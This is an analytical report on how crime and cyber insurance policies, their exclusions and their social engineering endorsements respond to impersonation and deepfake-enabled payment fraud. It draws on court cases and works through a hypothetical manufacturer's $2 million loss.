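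The Insurance Services Office filed an endorsement in 2015 that covers much of what this exclusion removes. PropertyCasualty360's *Fraudulent Impersonation* (2015) quotes part of the wording, under which the insurer pays for loss from "having, in good faith, transferred" money in reliance on an instruction supposedly from an employee, officer, director or other listed person. The loss is therefore covered by a separate agreement, with its own limit and conditions, rather than by the main computer fraud cover. Verisk's *Clever Criminals and the Evolving ISO Crime and Fidelity Program* explains that the 2022 revision put this agreement into the base forms. Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, calls the typical fraud the "Fake President" scam, a term that also fits many deepfake calls.

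Some insurers get the same result by narrowing the definition of computer fraud. Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss* describes SJ Computers' policy, which had limits of $1 million for computer fraud and $100,000 for social engineering. The policy's definition of computer fraud left out data that an employee entered "in reliance upon any fraudulent" instruction, and the two covers were mutually exclusive.

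This drafting is worse for the policyholder than an exclusion because it leaves them with the burden of proof. A business with such a policy should also be careful in its first notice to the insurer, where it can report exactly what happened without labeling the loss "social engineering".

### One fraud under two policies

The Office of the Special Deputy Receiver, an Illinois nonprofit that manages the estates of insolvent insurers, claimed for the same fraud under two policies. In June 2021 a criminal got into its chief financial officer's email account and used it to tell staff to wire money for "new investments" and to answer their questions. Hartford Fire Insurance Company's appeal brief (2026) lists eight wires over three weeks, totaling about $6.85 million. The office recovered nearly $3 million and sought the remaining amount, about $3.98 million.

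Hartford's policy was a financial institution bond, which is related to the crime policy. One endorsement, Rider 13, covered computer systems fraud. Another, Rider 17, covered email fraud up to $250,000, but only if the instruction appeared to come from a customer or someone acting for one. It required verification of transfers above $50,000 and excluded any other loss from paying "in reliance upon a fraudulent instruction sent to the Insured through electronic mail".

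The office argued that this exclusion limited only Rider 17, not Rider 13. In March 2025 a federal judge in Illinois disagreed, holding that both riders modified the whole bond, according to Simpson Thacher's *Insurance Law Alert* (2025). The judge dismissed the claim against Hartford.

The other insurer, HSB Specialty, had issued a cyber policy. It accepted that its social engineering cover applied, with a $250,000 sublimit, but refused to pay under its computer fraud cover. That cover applied to losses resulting directly from an outsider's fraudulent "input" of electronic data into a computer system. The judge refused to dismiss the computer fraud claim, reasoning that sending an email requires inputting data and that each wire transfer was a direct response to the emails.

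HSB also argued that the social engineering and computer fraud covers were mutually exclusive. An amendment made part of the social engineering cover exclusive with the computer fraud cover, but HSB had paid under a different part. A business that accepts a sublimit payment should therefore find out which clause the insurer is paying under.

The preliminary ruling against HSB let the claim proceed on the facts the office alleged, without deciding whether HSB owed the money. The judge's view of "input" could still help victims of a faked video meeting, since streaming a false picture to an employee's laptop also sends data into a computer. But the judge also relied on changes the hacker made to the executive's email account, and an impostor who only joins a meeting makes no such changes.

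The Seventh Circuit upheld the ruling for Hartford on June 18, 2026, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Office of the Special Deputy Receiver v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2026). On appeal, the office argued that a message from its own executive's account was not "sent to" the organization because it had traveled within it. Carlton Fields' *Seventh Circuit Finds That Fraudulent, Hacker-Directed Employee Transfers Not Covered Under Policy* explains that the court looked only at who received the email. The court also refused to read Rider 17's requirement of a supposed customer into the exclusion. Rider 13 still covered computer fraud that involved no emailed instruction, so the exclusion did not make that coverage illusory.

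The office's email fraud rider thus paid nothing for its loss and also blocked its claim under the larger computer fraud cover. A business buying social engineering cover should check whether the endorsement adds an exclusion, and whether that exclusion is broader than the new cover. If the endorsement covers only impersonation of customers or suppliers but the exclusion applies to every fraudulent instruction, the business is uninsured against someone impersonating its finance chief.

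Hartford's exclusion applies only to instructions sent by email, so a cloned voice on the telephone falls outside it. But the loss would still have to fit Rider 13, which required a fraudulent entry or change of data in the policyholder's system. A telephone call to an employee probably doesn't meet that requirement.

### The reported deepfake exclusions

*BOXX Insurance adds affirmative AI and deepfake coverage to Cyberboxx Business policy* (Recamara, 2026) reported that a number of insurers began excluding deepfake fraud from standard social engineering cover on January 1, 2026, while others expressly added cover for it. If true, this would be a serious change, because social engineering cover is what many victims have left after the other exclusions apply. But the article does not name any insurer that added such an exclusion or quote its wording.

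*The Deepfake Coverage Cliff* (2026), a blog post from Smart Insurance AI, does connect the date to particular forms, the Insurance Services Office endorsements CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08. It describes the first two as optional endorsements to commercial general liability policies, which cover claims that other people bring against the business. The CG prefix on all three marks them as general liability forms. An exclusion attached to a general liability policy cannot remove social engineering cover from a separate crime or cyber policy. The post still advises readers to ask whether these forms have cut their cyber cover, apparently confusing the two kinds of policy.

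Other evidence is mixed. The cyber insurer Coalition says some insurers are moving toward explicit deepfake exclusions, but it names none and sells its own deepfake cover. The law firm Fenwick describes cyber policies as the most stable source of cover for AI risks and says many insurers treat AI-assisted fraud as an extension of risks they already cover. The most specific support for the claim is Ward and Smith's warning about endorsements whose definitions leave out voice deepfakes or manipulated video, although it names no insurer either.

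None of these accounts identifies an insurer or a filed crime or cyber form with a deepfake exclusion dated January 1, 2026. The only forms they link to that date are for general liability. Some insurers may still have added such exclusions, since an insurer can write its own endorsement without announcing it. A business should check its renewal documents and ask its broker for the exact wording, but it has no good reason to assume that it lost cover at the start of the year.

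An insurer that relied on a deepfake exclusion would have to prove that AI made the fake. After an unrecorded phone call, that would be as hard for the insurer as for the policyholder. It would be easier after a video call, because hardly anyone can imitate a colleague's face without software.

### The exclusions and the manufacturer's $2 million

The table applies each exclusion to the manufacturer, assuming that the loss has already met the terms of a $5 million cover.

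| Exclusion | Does the method of deception matter? | Likely effect on the manufacturer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary parting | No | Serious threat if it applies to the whole policy; none if it is limited to theft and robbery |
| Authorized data entry (Travelers) | No | Bars the claim under Aqua Star; fails under American Tooling Center |
| Fraudulent documents (Travelers) | Yes, speech is probably not a document | Insurer can cite the emailed bank details; fails under American Tooling Center |
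| Exchange or purchase | No, but the pretext for the payment may | Probably fails |
| Fraudulent instructions (2015 standard form) | No | Bars computer fraud; funds transfer fraud may survive through the exception |
| Emailed instructions (Hartford) | Yes, it applies only to email | Probably bars the claim |

The purchase exclusion is slightly more likely to apply here than it was in American Tooling Center's case. The fake finance chief said the $2 million was for an acquisition, and the Travelers exclusion covers a purchase "whether or not fraudulent". But the impostor posed as a colleague rather than a seller, and offered the manufacturer nothing in return for the money.

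The argument would be closer under Hartford's wording. The manufacturer could say that it relied on the order given in the video meeting and that the later email only supplied an account number. The insurer would reply that the manufacturer couldn't have paid without that number. It could also cite Principle Solutions, where the court treated two messages as a single instruction. That reasoning helped the policyholder there, but here it would mean that part of the instruction came by email. The exclusion also covers losses resulting "indirectly" from reliance on an emailed instruction, so the insurer probably wins. The manufacturer would have a much stronger case if the impostor had read out the bank details during the meeting.

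With the Travelers wording, the result depends heavily on the court. The manufacturer's employee typed the details into the bank's portal, as American Tooling Center's treasurer did, so the exclusion would not bar the $1.95 million claim if the judge followed the Sixth Circuit. A judge who followed Aqua Star would reject the claim, even after accepting that the faked meeting was computer fraud.

If an exclusion defeats the larger claims, the manufacturer still has its social engineering cover, which pays at most $250,000. A general voluntary parting exclusion should not defeat that cover, for the reason the Texas court gave. An express deepfake exclusion in the endorsement could, and the insurer's best evidence would be the manufacturer's own account of a video call with a fake finance chief.

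## Reading the social engineering endorsement

If the larger covers don't pay, the manufacturer still has its social engineering endorsement. Insurers wrote this cover for impersonation fraud, but most endorsements list the people whose impersonation they cover, and some cover only requests sent by email.

### How the cover began

Chubb announced its Social Engineering Fraud Endorsement in August 2014 (Chubb, 2014). According to Insurance Journal's *Chubb Launches Crime Coverage for Payment Fraud*, Greg Bangs, who managed the insurer's crime business worldwide, said that crime policies pay when a third party takes money, whereas social engineering scams trick employees into sending it. Bangs had an interest in selling the endorsement, and some courts later found that ordinary crime policies did cover such losses. Still, Chubb won the *Brick* case on much the same distinction three years later.

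The endorsement covered payments to a supposed "vendor or client", and the deception could arrive by "email, telephone, letter or other means". A phone call in a supplier's cloned voice fits that wording, although Chubb wrote it long before criminals commonly used voice clones. But the announcement did not mention impostors who pose as the company's own executives. As described there, the endorsement would not cover a payment prompted by a deepfake of the finance chief.

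Hiscox announced a rival endorsement that November for deception by someone posing as a vendor, client "or even an employee". It covers deception by email, phone or other electronic means, according to Insurance Journal's *Hiscox Endorsement Covers Business Loss by Cyber Deception, Phishing* (2014). Chubb's description of social engineering now includes someone posing as an "authorized employee", and its Canadian page, *Social Engineering Fraud Coverage for Crime Insurance*, lists executive impersonation. A business that has renewed the same endorsement for years should check that it has the newer wording.

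The Insurance Services Office followed in 2015 with its Fraudulent Impersonation endorsement. Wilson explains in *ISO's "Fraudulent Impersonation" Crime Endorsement* that standard policies had long excluded losses from tricks and scams as a business risk. The new endorsement has two halves, and a business can buy either or both. The first covers instructions supposedly from an employee, partner, officer, director or trustee. The second covers instructions supposedly from customers and vendors, but only those with a written contract. A business that bought only the second half is not covered if someone impersonates its finance chief.

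The 2015 endorsement defines a "transfer instruction" as an instruction directing the business to transfer money, securities or other property. PropertyCasualty360 notes that the instruction can come by any route, even in person. The wording therefore covers instructions given by a cloned voice or in a faked video meeting, even though it doesn't mention AI.

When the Insurance Services Office moved this cover into its main crime forms in 2022, it also added cover for fraud that changes a supplier's or client's account details. PropertyCasualty360 summarizes the current cover as applying when the insured relies on a "change of account request" supposedly from an authorized person. The impostor in the manufacturer's case requested a new payment rather than a change to anyone's account details. Verisk's *Clever criminals and the evolving ISO crime fidelity program* presents the account-change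 cover as an addition to the existing cover for fraud by fake presidents, so the manufacturer should still qualify. It should check that its own form covers both kinds of request.

### Who, how, what and whose reliance

An endorsement's definition usually specifies whom the criminal must impersonate, how the message must arrive, what it must contain and who must rely on it. The first two requirements vary most between endorsements.

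Five other wordings show the range. Intact Insurance's *Social Engineering Fraud Coverage* (2020) is a Canadian crime endorsement, and the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement* is a 2026 form for law firms. The other three come from lawsuits. Carlton Fields' *No Coverage Under Cybercrime Endorsement for Florida Fraudulent Wire Transfer* describes Star Title's case against Illinois Union. PropertyCasualty360's *Court insured not covered for social engineering attack despite endorsement* (2026) reports on Gore, Kilpatrick & Dambrino's case against Spinnaker. The third lawsuit is the Fifth Circuit's *Blue Compass RV, L.L.C. v. Twin City Fire Insurance Company* (2026).

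| Wording | Whom the impostor must imitate | How the message may arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Chubb, 2014 announcement | Vendor or client | Email, telephone, letter or other means |
| Hiscox, 2014 announcement | Vendor, client or employee | Email, telephone or other electronic means |
| Insurance Services Office, 2015 | Employee, officer, director or similar; customer or vendor with a written contract | Any route |
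| Intact, 2020 | Vendor, client, or employee with authority to order payments | No limit in the insuring clause |
| Illinois Union (Star Title) | Employee, customer, client or vendor | Telephone, email, text or any other electronic instruction |
| Twin City (Blue Compass) | Employee, owner, vendor, customer, custodian or messenger | Any route |
| Spinnaker (Gore) | Employee, or someone who exchanges goods or services with the business for a fee | Email only |
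| Oregon State Bar fund, 2026 | No list; any third party may give the instruction | Written, electronic or telephone instructions |

Spinnaker's endorsement requires reliance on "an instruction transmitted via email". If a criminal phones an employee in the finance chief's voice and gives the amount and account number, the employee has no email to rely on, so the claim fails. It would also fail under a clause limited to written instructions.

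Some policy wording is broader than email but may not cover every form of communication. In The Law Society's *Deepfakes and the legal sector*, the broker Gallagher describes a British cyber policy for law firms that covers theft through "fraudulent electronic messages" and does not expressly exclude AI losses. A voicemail easily counts as an electronic message, but an insurer could argue that a live video meeting, though electronic, is a conversation rather than a message. The policyholder could reasonably answer that each side of a video call is sending the other sound and pictures, but a clause that mentions calls would be better.

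The Illinois Union wording includes "a telephone call", which describes a cloned voice on an ordinary line, and "any other electronic instruction", which fits a faked video meeting. Wording like this doesn't specify how the voice was made, so the business also doesn't have to prove that software made it.

In the New York scheme, the fake executive allegedly only vouched for a fake lawyer. The Insurance Services Office endorsement requires an instruction to transfer something, so a business deceived this way would have to argue, as Principle Solutions did, that the two impostors' messages were a single instruction. Twin City's definition covers the "intentional misleading of a person" to induce a payment, so a false assurance from a supposed chief executive would count without that argument.

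A request for a password is not an instruction to transfer money either. Coalition's *Bank Impersonation* reports a rise in early 2026 in criminals who pose as bank staff, obtain login details and make the transfers themselves. Funds transfer fraud cover suits that loss better. If the impostor instead persuades an employee to move the money, the business needs an endorsement that covers impersonation of a bank. Intact's definition of "vendor", for example, leaves out financial institutions.

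Spinnaker's endorsement refers to good-faith reliance on the message by the business's own employee, so a company whose outside bookkeeper pays its bills could have trouble claiming. Twin City's definition requires only that the criminal mislead "a person". When two employees release a payment, the second has often relied on the first and never spoken to the impostor, as happened at the manufacturer. This should not defeat a claim under either wording, because the first employee's reliance led to the transfer.

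### Gore and the invented client

On May 23, 2024, someone calling himself David Casteel of Brooks Machinery contacted Gore, Kilpatrick & Dambrino, a Mississippi law firm, through a lawyer directory. He asked for help collecting $158,850 from Mid-Delta Equipment. He signed the firm's fee agreement on June 3 and said the same day that Mid-Delta had agreed to pay. A check for the full amount arrived two days later.

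The firm deposited the check and asked its client for wire instructions. It called him to confirm them, kept $425 as its fee and wired him $158,425 on June 7. Ten days later the firm received the bounced check. The debt was fictitious, and the real David Casteel had never heard of the firm.

The firm's cyber policy had a social engineering endorsement, but Spinnaker refused to pay. Darwick (2024), a lawyer for the insurer, explained why in a letter to the firm. The endorsement covered emailed instructions that purported to come from someone who "exchanges, or is under contract to exchange" goods or services with the firm but actually came from an impostor. Darwick argued that this required three parties: the firm, a real client and an impostor posing as that client, and that the fraudster, the only person the firm had dealt with, could not be both client and impostor.

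A federal judge in Mississippi agreed and dismissed the lawsuit on March 31, 2026, according to Simpson Thacher's *No Coverage Under Cyber Policy For Law Firm Defrauded By Imposter* (2026). The judge reasoned that the real Casteel "is not and has never been Gore's client", so an email in his name did not purport to come from a client. The firm argued that the fraudster had become a client by signing the agreement, but this further weakened its case, because a client who sends his own instructions is not impersonating a client.

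Lawyers who represent policyholders have criticized the ruling. The Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog argues that the judge ignored the word "purporting". It says the endorsement required only that the email look as if it came from a real client, and that a fraudster does not become a real client by signing a contract under a false name. National Law Review's *Mississippi Federal Court Finds Social Engineering Endorsement Required Pre-Existing Business Relationship* (2026) also disagrees with the judge, but points out that the firm could have bought an endorsement without this restriction.

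The insurer's reading is the more natural one, because impersonating a client normally means impersonating an existing client. But the firm's reading is not far-fetched, since the email seemed to the lawyer who opened it to come from a businessman named Casteel who was under contract with the firm. If the firm's reading is reasonable, the usual rule on unclear wording should have favored the firm. Another judge could well decide the point differently, because this trial court ruling does not bind other judges.

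The Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog suggests that Spinnaker might have won anyway, because the firm arguably relied on its telephone call as well as the email. Darwick did not take that position in its letter, although it reserved the right to raise other defenses. Denying coverage because of the call would be harsh, since insurers want businesses to confirm payment requests by telephone. But the argument is likely to come up again under email-only forms. A criminal can email a request and then use a cloned voice to "confirm" it, and the insurer could say that the voice persuaded the employee. The business could answer that the employee still relied on the email and that the call only removed a doubt about it.

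### Star Title and the fake lender

Criminals defrauded Star Title, a Florida company that handles property sales, by imitating a business that had a real role in one of its deals. In summer 2019 a homeowner hired Star Title and named Capital Mortgage Services of Texas as his lender. Someone posing as a Capital Mortgage employee then emailed a statement of the amount needed to pay off the loan, with wire instructions, and a matching fax arrived too. One Star Title employee started the payment, another approved it, and the company sent about $181,000 to the criminals.

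Illinois Union's endorsement covered deception by a person posing as an "employee, customer, client or vendor". The trial judge held in *Star Title Partners of Palm Harbor v Illinois Union Insurance* (2021) that a mortgage lender was none of these, and also relied on the endorsement's verification requirement. The Eleventh Circuit affirmed the result in *Star Title Partners of Palm Harbor, LLC v. Illinois Union Insurance Company* (2022). Star Title argued that it served the lender by delivering the money, and that the lender served Star Title by crediting the money to the seller's loan. The court answered that the two companies only shared a client.

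This decision is harder to criticize than Gore, because the endorsement covered impersonation of only a short list of people, and a lender is not obviously on it. It is also more worrying for many businesses, because companies routinely pay people who are neither customers nor suppliers, such as a lender, the other side's lawyer in an acquisition, a joint venture partner or a tax office. The endorsement covered telephone calls, but a claim over a call that perfectly cloned a loan officer's voice would still have failed because the lender was not on the list.

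A policyholder can also be worse off when the person impersonated is on the list. Blue Compass, a dealer in recreational vehicles, paid $1,251,068.34 to a criminal posing as the builder of its new sales center. Twin City paid $100,000 under the policy's "Deception Fraud" cover and cited an exclusion that removed deception fraud from the other covers, which had $2 million limits. To avoid the exclusion, Blue Compass argued that the criminal had not imitated a vendor. It said that a vendor had to sell "goods or services" and that the builder sold neither, because the value of its work lay in a finished building. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that construction work is a service in the ordinary sense of the word.

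Blue Compass lost, but the argument could work for a company with different facts. Under such a policy, the exclusion does not apply if the criminal impersonates someone who is not on the list, and the loss may then qualify for one of the larger covers. If the criminals had impersonated a lender, as they did at Star Title, Blue Compass would have had a much better case for escaping the exclusion. It would still have had to show that the loss was computer fraud or funds transfer fraud.

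### Whether a fake of a real executive avoids the problem

Gore should not defeat a claim over a deepfake of a real executive. The real finance chief works for the manufacturer and did not give the order, so there are three parties even on Darwick's reading. Spinnaker's endorsement also has a separate part for instructions that purport to come from "an employee of the Named Insured", and the ruling on supposed clients did not depend on that part. Star Title's list also included employees.

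The impostor does have to imitate the right kind of person for the loss to be covered. Suppose a criminal claims to be a newly hired treasury director, using a generated face and voice that belong to no one. An insurer could extend Gore's reasoning about invented clients and argue that an invented employee is not an employee. The policyholder would rely on the word "purporting" and make the same arguments that failed in Mississippi. Criminals have good reason to imitate a real executive, because a familiar face is more persuasive, but an invented face is easier to make, and nobody can notice small errors in it because there is no real person to compare it with.

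The impersonated executive may also be a real person who works for a company other than the policyholder, as the head of the German parent did in the British energy case. The Insurance Services Office's 2015 endorsement lists directors and trustees, so it would help with a fake one, but it refers to the policyholder's *own* directors. Twin City's definition includes an "owner of the Insured", which might cover the parent itself but does not clearly cover one of its managers. Intact's form also requires the supposed employee to be someone the business has authorized to order payments, so a finance chief qualifies but a colleague in sales might not.

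Of the people fraudsters usually impersonate, the outside lawyer is the weakest basis for a claim. If the business has never hired the real lawyer or the real firm, Gore suggests that the lawyer is not someone who exchanges services with it. The business would then have to base its claim on the fake executive who introduced the lawyer. The Oregon fund's wording would make this unnecessary, because it covers instructions from any third party. It would also seem to solve the identity problem in both Gore and Star Title, though the fund requires the business to authenticate the instruction by another method first.

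### Endorsements that name deepfakes

Some insurers now sell cover that explicitly mentions deepfakes. Their announcements can sound alike, but a deepfake endorsement may reimburse stolen money, pay for help after a damaging fake appears online, or do both.

Coalition has announced two such endorsements. The first widened its funds transfer fraud cover to include a fraudulent instruction "transmitted through the use of deepfakes" or other AI (Coalition, 2024). It was available for cyber policies in Canada and for policies in the American surplus lines market, where insurers have more freedom over their wording.

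Coalition (2025) announced the second, the Deepfake Response Endorsement, on December 9, 2025. It provides a forensic firm's written analysis of a suspected deepfake, legal work to get the fake removed from online platforms, and help from a public relations firm. Coalition's examples are fakes of a chief executive making inflammatory remarks and an employee criticizing their employer's products. The announcement does not offer to replace money that an employee has sent to a criminal. With only this endorsement, the manufacturer might get an expert report on the fake finance chief but nothing toward its $2 million. The report could still help with a claim under another policy if some recording of the fake survived.

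Coalition has since put the payment cover into its main Canadian policy. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the form Coalition has used for new quotes since March 10, 2026, expressly includes "deepfake-enabled social engineering" in funds transfer fraud. Businesses in Quebec still get the older form.

BOXX Insurance (2026), part of the Zurich group, announced its AI endorsement on July 22, 2026. A copy of the release on a Canadian industry website is dated January 22, which must be wrong because it cites a KPMG survey from March 2. The endorsement extends BOXX's cyber policy for businesses to cover social engineering and security failures that involve AI or deepfakes. Erik Tifft, BOXX's head of underwriting, said the company had updated its wording because impostors can get employees to hand over credentials or misdirect payments "without an actual breach".

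This suggests that BOXX's endorsement, unlike Coalition's from December 2025, will pay for misdirected money. But the release does not quote the endorsement, so a buyer should check which insuring agreement it changes. The endorsement may not raise the amount available. Douglas's *The future of cyber coverage*, an article sponsored by BOXX, puts that amount at up to $250,000 per loss for financial crime.

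Express wording on deepfakes is most valuable when the existing clause is narrow, because it could extend an email-only clause to cloned voices. It does little for a clause that already covers telephone calls and electronic instructions, except discourage a dispute. If a sentence about AI is the only basis for covering a telephone call, the policyholder may again have to prove that the voice was AI-generated. Neutral wording with a sentence confirming that it includes deepfakes is better than either alone.

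The sentence about deepfakes does not necessarily add anyone to the list of people whose impersonation is covered, either. An insurer could accept that a cloned voice is a covered method and still refuse to pay because the voice belonged to a lender, who is not on the list.

No court appears to have ruled on whether an insurer must pay for a transfer induced by a deepfake. Gore, Star Title and Blue Compass all concerned email fraud, though Gore also involved some supporting calls and Star Title a fax. Kennedys' *Deepfake deception* warns that deepfake losses may be covered only by narrower crime, fraud or media liability insurance, or not at all. For now, a business can reduce that uncertainty only by getting clearer policy wording before a loss. The Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog's *Cyber fraud insurance coverage gaps* (2026) suggests asking the broker which schemes the policy covers,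 including telephone and AI fraud, and not accepting "You have cyber coverage" as an answer.

### The manufacturer under three forms

Whatever its wording, the manufacturer's endorsement pays at most $250,000, and a verification condition could defeat the claim because neither employee called the finance chief back. Apart from that condition, the wording still makes a considerable difference.

Suppose the endorsement, like Spinnaker's, covers only instructions sent by email. The insurer would say the order to pay doesn't qualify, because the impostor gave it during the video meeting. But the bank details arrived by email a few minutes later, from an address that seemed to be the finance chief's, and the employee could not have paid without them. The manufacturer can cite Principle Solutions and argue that the meeting and the email formed one instruction. If the policy also had Hartford's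 exclusion for emailed instructions, the insurer would want the same email to count as an instruction under the exclusion but not under the endorsement, which would be awkward to argue.

The manufacturer has the slightly stronger argument. The endorsement requires a loss "resulting directly" from reliance on the email, and the employee believed the email because of the meeting. If the impostor had read out the account number on screen and sent nothing afterward, the manufacturer would have only the first email, which asked for help and supplied a link, and would probably collect nothing.

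The claim is straightforward under the 2015 Insurance Services Office endorsement with the employee half selected. An impostor posing as a company officer instructed the manufacturer to transfer money, and the manufacturer did so in good faith. The result would be the same if the whole fraud had taken place over an ordinary telephone line.

Neutral wording on the channel does not guarantee payment, however. Intact's insuring clause would also fit the impersonation of a finance chief, but the form excludes loss from any investment in securities or "ownership in any corporation", whether or not the investment is genuine. The manufacturer's impostor said the $2 million was for a confidential acquisition. The manufacturer can reply that it lost the money to an impostor and never made an investment, but the words "whether or not" weaken that argument. Fake acquisitions were also the pretext at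 Medidata and Principle Solutions, so this exclusion could matter in many cases of executive impersonation. Intact's form is also limited to acts or events in Canada and the United States, whereas the Insurance Services Office endorsement applies worldwide. Intact could therefore dispute a claim if the criminals called from elsewhere.

Coalition and BOXX attach their deepfake wording to cyber policies, but suppose the manufacturer's crime insurer had added a similar sentence expressly covering instructions sent by deepfake. The faked meeting would qualify even if the rest of the endorsement covered only emails. The employee's account of seeing the finance chief's face, together with the meeting log, should persuade a court that software made the fake. If the fraud had involved only a telephone call, the manufacturer might be unable to prove that software was used, and would have to rely on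 the email-only wording.

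## Working out how much would be paid

On its $2 million loss, the manufacturer could collect as much as $1.95 million or nothing at all. A business can estimate its own figure by taking these steps in order:

1. Establish whose money the criminals took.
2. Subtract anything the business has already recovered.
3. Identify the insuring agreement that responds, and check whether it rules out the others.
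4. Subtract the retention, from either the loss or the limit as the policy directs.
5. Apply the limit or sublimit, then any cap on the total for the policy period.
6. Add what other policies owe.

### Whose loss it was

The first step is easy when a company has paid a criminal from its own account, but harder when criminals have impersonated the company to deceive one of its customers.

In January 2021, someone posing as the president of Door Systems, a fire-door distributor, emailed a customer that owed it at least $395,000. The customer wired that sum to the impostor. The two companies recovered $160,419.20, according to IRMI, and Door Systems claimed the other $234,580 from its cyber insurers. Insurance Law Alert's *California Appellate Court Rules That Email Impersonation Scheme Did Not Result In...* (2024) reports that the insurers accepted the claim under "Push Payment Fraud" cover,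 which had a $50,000 limit. They refused to pay under "Corporate Identity Theft" cover, which had a $250,000 limit but required a direct financial loss to the company.

The California Court of Appeal sided with the insurers in June 2024. The customer still owed Door Systems the unpaid balance, so the customer, not Door Systems, had lost money to the fraud. Door Systems argued that it could not make the customer pay twice, because California's "imposter rule" can protect a payer who took reasonable care. The court answered that this rule applies to negotiable instruments such as checks, which don't include wire transfers.

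That answer may not hold in every case. In another California appeal, Thomas v. Corbyn (2025), a settlement payment had gone to a criminal, and the court put the loss on the party best placed to prevent the fraud. According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, the payer had missed warning signs including a slightly wrong email address, a dead phone number and a sudden switch from check to wire. The Door Systems decision is unpublished, so the later Thomas ruling is likely to carry more weight.

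Suppose a criminal clones the finance chief's voice and persuades one of the manufacturer's customers to pay its bill into a new account. If the customer still owes the money, the manufacturer has an unpaid invoice and probably no crime loss. But a good voice clone gives the customer fewer warning signs. If the criminal had also been reading the manufacturer's email, a court might decide that the manufacturer was better placed to stop the fraud and had lost its right to payment. The manufacturer would then have a loss, though its insurer could still dispute whether the loss was direct.

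A crime policy may also not cover stolen money that belongs to other people. RealPage, a property management software company, lost funds to a phishing scheme, and its crime insurer reimbursed only the part earmarked as RealPage's own fees. The policy required RealPage to own, lease or hold the money, and the Fifth Circuit agreed with the insurer in 2021 that RealPage did not own, lease or hold the rest, according to Carlton Fields. The manufacturer does not have this problem because the whole $2 million was its own.

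### Retention, sublimit and annual cap

The insurer usually subtracts the retention from the loss and pays the rest, up to the limit. A $2 million loss less a $50,000 retention leaves $1.95 million, which the insurer would pay in full under the $5 million limit, but it would pay only $250,000 under the sublimit. Some policies instead subtract the retention from the sublimit, which reduces the payment to $200,000. The table also shows a $25 million loss, about the size of Arup's.

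| Cover that responds | Payment on $2 million | Payment on $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Computer or funds transfer fraud | $1.95 million (97.5%) | $5 million (20%) |
| Endorsement, retention taken from the loss | $250,000 (12.5%) | $250,000 (1%) |
| Endorsement, retention taken from the sublimit | $200,000 (10%) | $200,000 (0.8%) |

The payout for the smaller loss depends almost entirely on which cover applies. The company would still be $20 million short on the larger loss even if its computer fraud claim succeeded completely.

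If the bank had recalled $500,000 before the insurer paid, the computer fraud payment would fall to $1.45 million, but the endorsement would still pay $250,000 unless the remaining loss dropped below $300,000. Crime forms commonly credit money recovered after payment first to the part of the loss above the limit, then to the insurer and last to the retention. On those terms, the manufacturer would keep the whole $500,000 if it had been paid $250,000 under the endorsement, but would owe it all to the insurer if it had been paid $1.95 million under the computer fraud cover.

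An aggregate limit caps everything the insurer pays during the policy period. If the manufacturer had already collected $100,000 that year over a fake invoice, a $250,000 aggregate would leave $150,000 for the video-call fraud. If the sublimit applies to each loss instead, the payout depends on the number of losses. Policies often treat a connected series of acts as one loss, so a victim who made 15 payments, as Arup did, should expect $250,000 under a $250,000 sublimit, rather than the $3.75 million that 15 separate losses would yield.

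### The sublimits on sale

Ward and Smith put the common range for social engineering endorsements at $25,000 to $250,000. DeField and colleagues report that crime policies often cap this cover at $250,000 or less, even for construction and real estate companies that regularly send several million dollars at a time. In *Fidelity and crime*, a forecast from the broker WTW, Nitowski (2026) expected a higher range for 2026, with sublimits of $250,000 to $1 million.

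The difference probably reflects the businesses each source advises, since a large broker's clients tend to be bigger companies. None of these sources gives a count of policies, so the ranges describe what practitioners see. The manufacturer would collect $1 million, half its loss, with a sublimit at the top of WTW's range. It would collect $25,000 with a sublimit at the bottom of Ward and Smith's range, or nothing if the $50,000 retention were subtracted from that sublimit.

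These caps are high enough for some deepfake frauds. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) describes a claim that the insurer Coalition handled this year, in which an employee joined a Microsoft Teams call with a deepfake of the parent company's chief executive. The impersonator discussed a confidential acquisition in Asia, a fake law firm confirmed the payment details, and the employee sent $190,000 to Hong Kong. Under the manufacturer's sublimit and retention, the insurer would pay $140,000 on a covered loss of that size. The average email-compromise loss in the FBI's figures, about $123,000, is also below a $250,000 cap.

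### SJ Computers and the choice between two limits

In *SJ Computers, LLC v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2022), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, both sides agreed that the policy covered the loss and disagreed only about which limit applied. According to the opinion, a criminal sent SJ Computers' purchasing manager false invoices in a real supplier's name, with new bank details, then broke into the manager's email account and forwarded the invoices to the chief executive. The chief executive called the supplier to confirm the change, got no answer and left a voicemail, but wired $593,555 when the payment deadline arrived without a call back.

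SJ Computers first claimed under its social engineering cover, which had a $100,000 limit. It later asked Travelers to treat the loss as computer fraud, which was covered up to $1 million. Travelers agreed to pay only the $100,000, about 17% of the loss, and SJ Computers sued for the rest.

Chief Judge Schiltz dismissed the lawsuit in August 2022. The policy stated that computer fraud "does not include Social Engineering Fraud", and its social engineering cover excluded computer fraud, so no loss could qualify as both. Because the facts met the definition of social engineering fraud, the $1 million computer fraud limit was unavailable, however much the criminal had used a computer.

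SJ Computers tried to separate the hacking of the manager's account from the payment that followed. Schiltz doubted that anyone could divide a single fraud this way, and said that even if they could, the company "did not suffer a penny of financial loss" when the criminal sent the emails. The company also suggested that its purchasing manager might not be its employee, which Schiltz called frivolous.

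The decision is a serious problem for the manufacturer if its policy has similar wording. Schiltz distinguished American Tooling Center and Ernst & Haas, the best precedents for a broad reading of computer fraud, because neither court had analyzed a policy that, like the manufacturer's, has both kinds of cover. If the wording makes the two mutually exclusive, the claim is worth $250,000 regardless of whether a faked video meeting counts as computer fraud.

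Travelers had also rewritten its Exclusion H. The version in American Tooling Center applied to fraudulent documents and written instruments, and the version in SJ Computers added "instructions". A caller using a cloned voice gives an instruction, but the exclusion still applies only if the employee uses it as "source documentation", which is an odd way to describe something heard on a call.

SJ Computers' policy covered deception by "a natural person", so an insurer using that wording might refuse to pay if an automated voice agent conducted the whole call. The separate exclusion for employees who rely on false instructions could also defeat the computer fraud claim, leaving the victim with nothing. The business would argue that a person set the agent to work, but it would do better to have the "natural person" wording removed at renewal.

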